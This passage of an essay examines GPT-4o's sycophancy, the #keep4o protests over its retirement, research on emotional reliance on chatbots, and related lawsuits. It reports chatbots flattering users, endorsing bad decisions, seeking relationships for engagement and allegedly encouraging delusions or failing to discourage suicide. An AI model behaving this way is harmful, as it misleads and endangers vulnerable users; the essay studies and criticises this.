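Controls like these suit differences in taste. Some people find exclamation marks cheering and others can't stand them, and OpenAI needn't decide for everyone. But if the harm comes from endorsement, as Cheng and colleagues found, turning the warmth down won't protect a user whose bad decision the model still approves of. Turning it up should be harmless only if it changes nothing else, which isn't guaranteed. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm, without any training, accuracy still fell in some cases, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than with training.

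Users also affect how sycophantic a model is without changing any settings. The British government's AI Security Institute found that the way people phrase a message, including how certain they say they are, makes a measurable difference. Few people will know this, and those who most need a candid answer may be the least likely to ask for one. So OpenAI can let users choose the tone, but it can't rely on them to manage the sycophancy. Someone who has stopped taking their pills and set the warmth to maximum should get the same facts as everyone else, and OpenAI can check this far better than that person can.

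## Attachment to GPT-4o and emotional reliance on chatbots

The protests over GPT-4o left the largest public record of people who missed the old ChatGPT. Altman had heard from the users in his remark before the protests began, and he never identified them, so nobody can tell how many of them later protested. But researchers have since sorted thousands of the protesters' posts, which show what people valued in the model and what they held against OpenAI.

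### What the protesters wrote

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published by 381 X accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. The shares look low partly because most posts fitted none of Lai's ten categories. Of the 611 that fitted at least one, two thirds expressed attachment.

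Some of these users had named their ChatGPT and thought of the model as the person. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and complained of losing it without notice.

Lai also tested whether the loss of choice changed how people protested. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned this loss, against 14.9% of the others, and in about half of the 31 posts with words like "forced" or "imposed". Lai found no such link with the language of grief. So part of the anger was about how OpenAI had removed the model, and someone could feel it without being attached to GPT-4o.

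*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) draws on a far larger set of 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. The posts run from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes GPT-4o's final retirement. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller sibling of the disputed model, to sort them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its manner or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two reasons. Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on only 200 posts, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

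Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, found attachment in 78% of 74 Japanese posts from the first 48 hours, compared with 38% of 76 English posts. Naito attributes the difference to culture, but with so few posts, nearly all from X, it could also reflect who happened to be posting that weekend. Even so, it is a reason not to apply Lai's English figure to everyone.

These percentages don't measure how common attachment is among ChatGPT's users. A hashtag for keeping GPT-4o attracts people who want to keep it, and those who accepted GPT-5 had no reason to use it. The keenest users also post the most, and the accounts Wu studied averaged almost ten posts each. Some of the pleas may not have been in the users' own words. In a thread preserved in timkellogg.me's *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*, an OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote that many of the private messages asking for GPT-4o's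 return were "clearly written by 4o". Someone replied that the scary thing was that 4o hadn't written them.

The posts are also about a model's removal, and people may have missed more than its flattery, such as a familiar voice, a good writing partner or an option they had paid for. None of the three researchers recorded whether the posters had other people to support them, and it was the lack of such support that Altman found heartbreaking. Individual posts come closer to showing this. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who wrote of having "lost my only friend overnight". Another post about losing an only friend referred to GPT-4.5, so the attachment wasn't always to GPT-4o.

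### How many people are attached

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that 0.1% of users chose the model each day, which others converted into very different headcounts. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the number at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. Other reports took 0.1% of roughly 800 million weekly users and got 800,000. OpenAI didn't say whether it meant daily or weekly users. Daily users are the more natural base for a daily share, but 100 million seems low, since it would mean that only one in eight weekly users used ChatGPT on a given day. The true number was probably between 100,000 and 800,000.

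The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's appeal, because most users couldn't choose it. APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault*, quoting PC Mag, reports that free users had already had to move to the newer model. If, for illustration, one user in twenty pays, then 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. Even the adjusted figure doesn't measure how many people were attached to the model, since it includes people who liked it for writing adverts and, on most days, misses someone who confided in it every Sunday.

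At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, Altman estimated that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT, according to Roytburg. He didn't define "unhealthy." ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, and 1% of them would have been seven million, so a share well below 1% could still be a large number of people.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. OpenAI was looking for signs of emotional reliance, as distinct from healthy use.

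OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to count. It hasn't published its detector's error rates, but invented ones show why. If 0.1% of users were over-attached, and the detector caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag 0.08% of users correctly and about 0.07% wrongly. That adds up to the published 0.15%, with nearly half the flags mistaken. The detector also relies only on what people type, so it may miss someone who has stopped calling their friends but never mentions it.

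Using a chatbot for comfort is far more common than depending on one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users turned to general-purpose products like ChatGPT.

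### Whether chatbot company does people good

Talking to a chatbot seems to ease loneliness for a while. In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants were roughly a fifth less lonely just after a session than just before it. Loneliness also gradually fell over the week among participants without a chatbot, and the researchers suspected that the study's daily check-ins had felt caring.

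It is harder to establish whether the relief lasts. In a joint study, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

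The result that drew most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it, and seeing less of other people, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started the month. This surprised the researchers, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so heavy use may make people lonely, or people who were having a bad month may have talked to it more. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, and most showed little dependence, so few can have resembled someone whose main source of encouragement is ChatGPT.

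Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour, which gives better evidence of cause. They adjusted the inner workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship. They had 2,028 adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later, which made them close to a comparison group without a chatbot.

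In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. The relationship-seeking versions also made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. People kept wanting these conversations even though they enjoyed them less. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

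This is relevant to how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. Users who click to approve an answer show how much they like it now, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that such short-term preferences overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot later. It is less directly relevant to the users Altman described. Most adults in a census-matched sample presumably have somebody to talk to, and the chatbot could have helped a few people a good deal even though the average showed no benefit.

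A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared three weeks of daily chats with three weeks of word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial's 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or in their relationships with other people.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of people who had chosen a chatbot for themselves, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged had lower well-being, which the study attributes mainly to spending less time with people in person. Users whose engagement was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation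 of time with others went with about 0.14 of well-being. Together, these figures imply a tiny loss of well-being, just over 0.02 standard deviations. The study also measured time with others and well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness may have led people to go out less.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) comes closest to the situation Altman described. In its experiments, participants said whether they would rather tell a person or an AI model about a recent emotional experience, then chatted for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random. Only those who had wanted the AI found its support better than a human's. But talking to it made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever they had wanted at first. Among the 981 people in the MIT trial, the team also found that daily conversations had shifted preferences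 towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

If the users Altman described would have preferred a kind parent or friend, ChatGPT may have comforted them less than it comforts people who prefer machines, yet still have drawn them back. This is a guess based on five-minute chats with strangers in an experiment. A stranger is a poor substitute for a parent, and people who have nobody aren't choosing between a human and a machine.

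### Crises and lawsuits

Trials of a few minutes a day are unlikely to catch the worst outcomes, which are rare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has gathered about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Most involve GPT-4o, but it was ChatGPT's default for fifteen months, so it would appear in many of them even if it were no worse than other models.

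*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on complete conversations from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Transcripts are better evidence than recollections because they preserve what the model wrote. These can't be used to estimate how often such harm happens, because the researchers advertised for people with bad experiences and left out logs with no sign of delusion. Some participants came through the Human Line Project and some had already appeared in the press, so adding the tallies from these sources together would count some people more than once.

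Families and users have also gone to court. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 a California judge combined 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns, and at least one who had killed somebody else. Lawyers for the victims allege that OpenAI put engagement before safety. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued the company, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

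There are also accounts of GPT-4o helping people. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of killing himself one night in April, and he cried when he heard that OpenAI would retire it. Nobody knows what would have happened to him, or to most of the people in the lawsuits, without it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be more than a million people. Among so many, some would die and some would survive whichever model they used, so the number of stories on each side is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o helped or harmed people. What GPT-4o wrote to people in danger is more useful evidence, and the court cases may make more of it public.

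### Who should decide

Many of GPT-4o's defenders say the support was real and theirs to choose. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 20% called for more control over which model people use, and 13% objected to portrayals of users as addicted, deluded or fake. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes a user who called the model "a vital accessibility aid" and another who said it supported people with chronic illness and disabilities. Adults choose friends, hobbies and religions that others think are bad for them, and they don't have to prove the benefit first. Someone who is housebound may also have little to replace GPT-4o with.

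GPT-4o helped to form users' preference for a supportive chatbot. OpenAI had trained it on what users approved of, and if Kirk and colleagues are right, wanting such a chatbot is a poor guide to how much good it does. The same is true of many things that adults are free to buy, so this is a better argument for telling people about the risk than for overruling them, except when someone is losing touch with reality and can't weigh the risk at all.

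In *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry*, John Gruber of the technology blog Daring Fireball quotes people mourning GPT-4o as a partner or a best friend. He concludes that they need help, and that "that help isn't going to come from a chatbot". He finds the model's charm transparently phony and is surprised that so many people seem to have been fooled by it. He has more sympathy for customers who lost a choice of models, and thinks they deserved notice but not permanent access to the old models.

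Gruber may be right about some of the people he quotes, but a post written on a bad day isn't enough to diagnose someone. People can also become attached to a chatbot without being fooled by it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that seemed to come from teenagers. The writers felt guilt, grief or distress despite knowing that the companion was artificial. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help some isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, while others might grieve for it as they would for a friend.

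OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to point attached users towards other people. In OpenAI's model answer to someone who prefers talking to AI, ChatGPT says it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". That is a sensible reply to a person who has friends, but someone whom nobody has ever supported might find it painful.

The Decoder argues that GPT-4o's ability to connect emotionally with users made it both popular and dangerous, and that managers overrode their staff's warning about sycophancy because they put engagement first. OpenAI's eventual withdrawal of the model reveals little about its earlier motives, because by then few paying customers still adored it and the lawsuits were mounting. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain, which the public announcement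 didn't mention.

Altman's position has stayed between these camps. In a post on X on 10–11 August 2025, a few days after Abram's interview came out, he wrote that attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that removing them suddenly had been a mistake. He was glad that people used ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach. He thought heavy reliance was fine if people were reaching their own goals and growing more satisfied with their lives over the years. He thought it was bad if they felt better after each chat while ChatGPT nudged them away from their longer-term well-being, or if they wanted to use it less and felt unable to. He was "uneasy" about a future in which people trusted ChatGPT with their most important decisions.

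Altman's rule was to "treat adult users like adults", which sounds like the protesters' demand, but he added that this would sometimes mean pushing back on users to make sure they were getting what they really wanted. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. For people who valued GPT-4o as a confidant, the switch came at the moments they had chosen it for. About a fifth of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand opposed interventions of this kind.

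In October 2025, during a livestream dominated by questions about GPT-4o, Altman said that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others harm "that they really didn't want". He promised to keep it available to paying adults. Three months later, OpenAI announced its retirement in a post that again used the phrase "treating adults like adults". On 6 February 2026, a week before the retirement, viewers posted thousands of messages about GPT-4o in the chat of a live podcast. Without mentioning the retirement, Altman told the hosts that relationships with chatbots were something to worry about more and "no longer an abstract concept".
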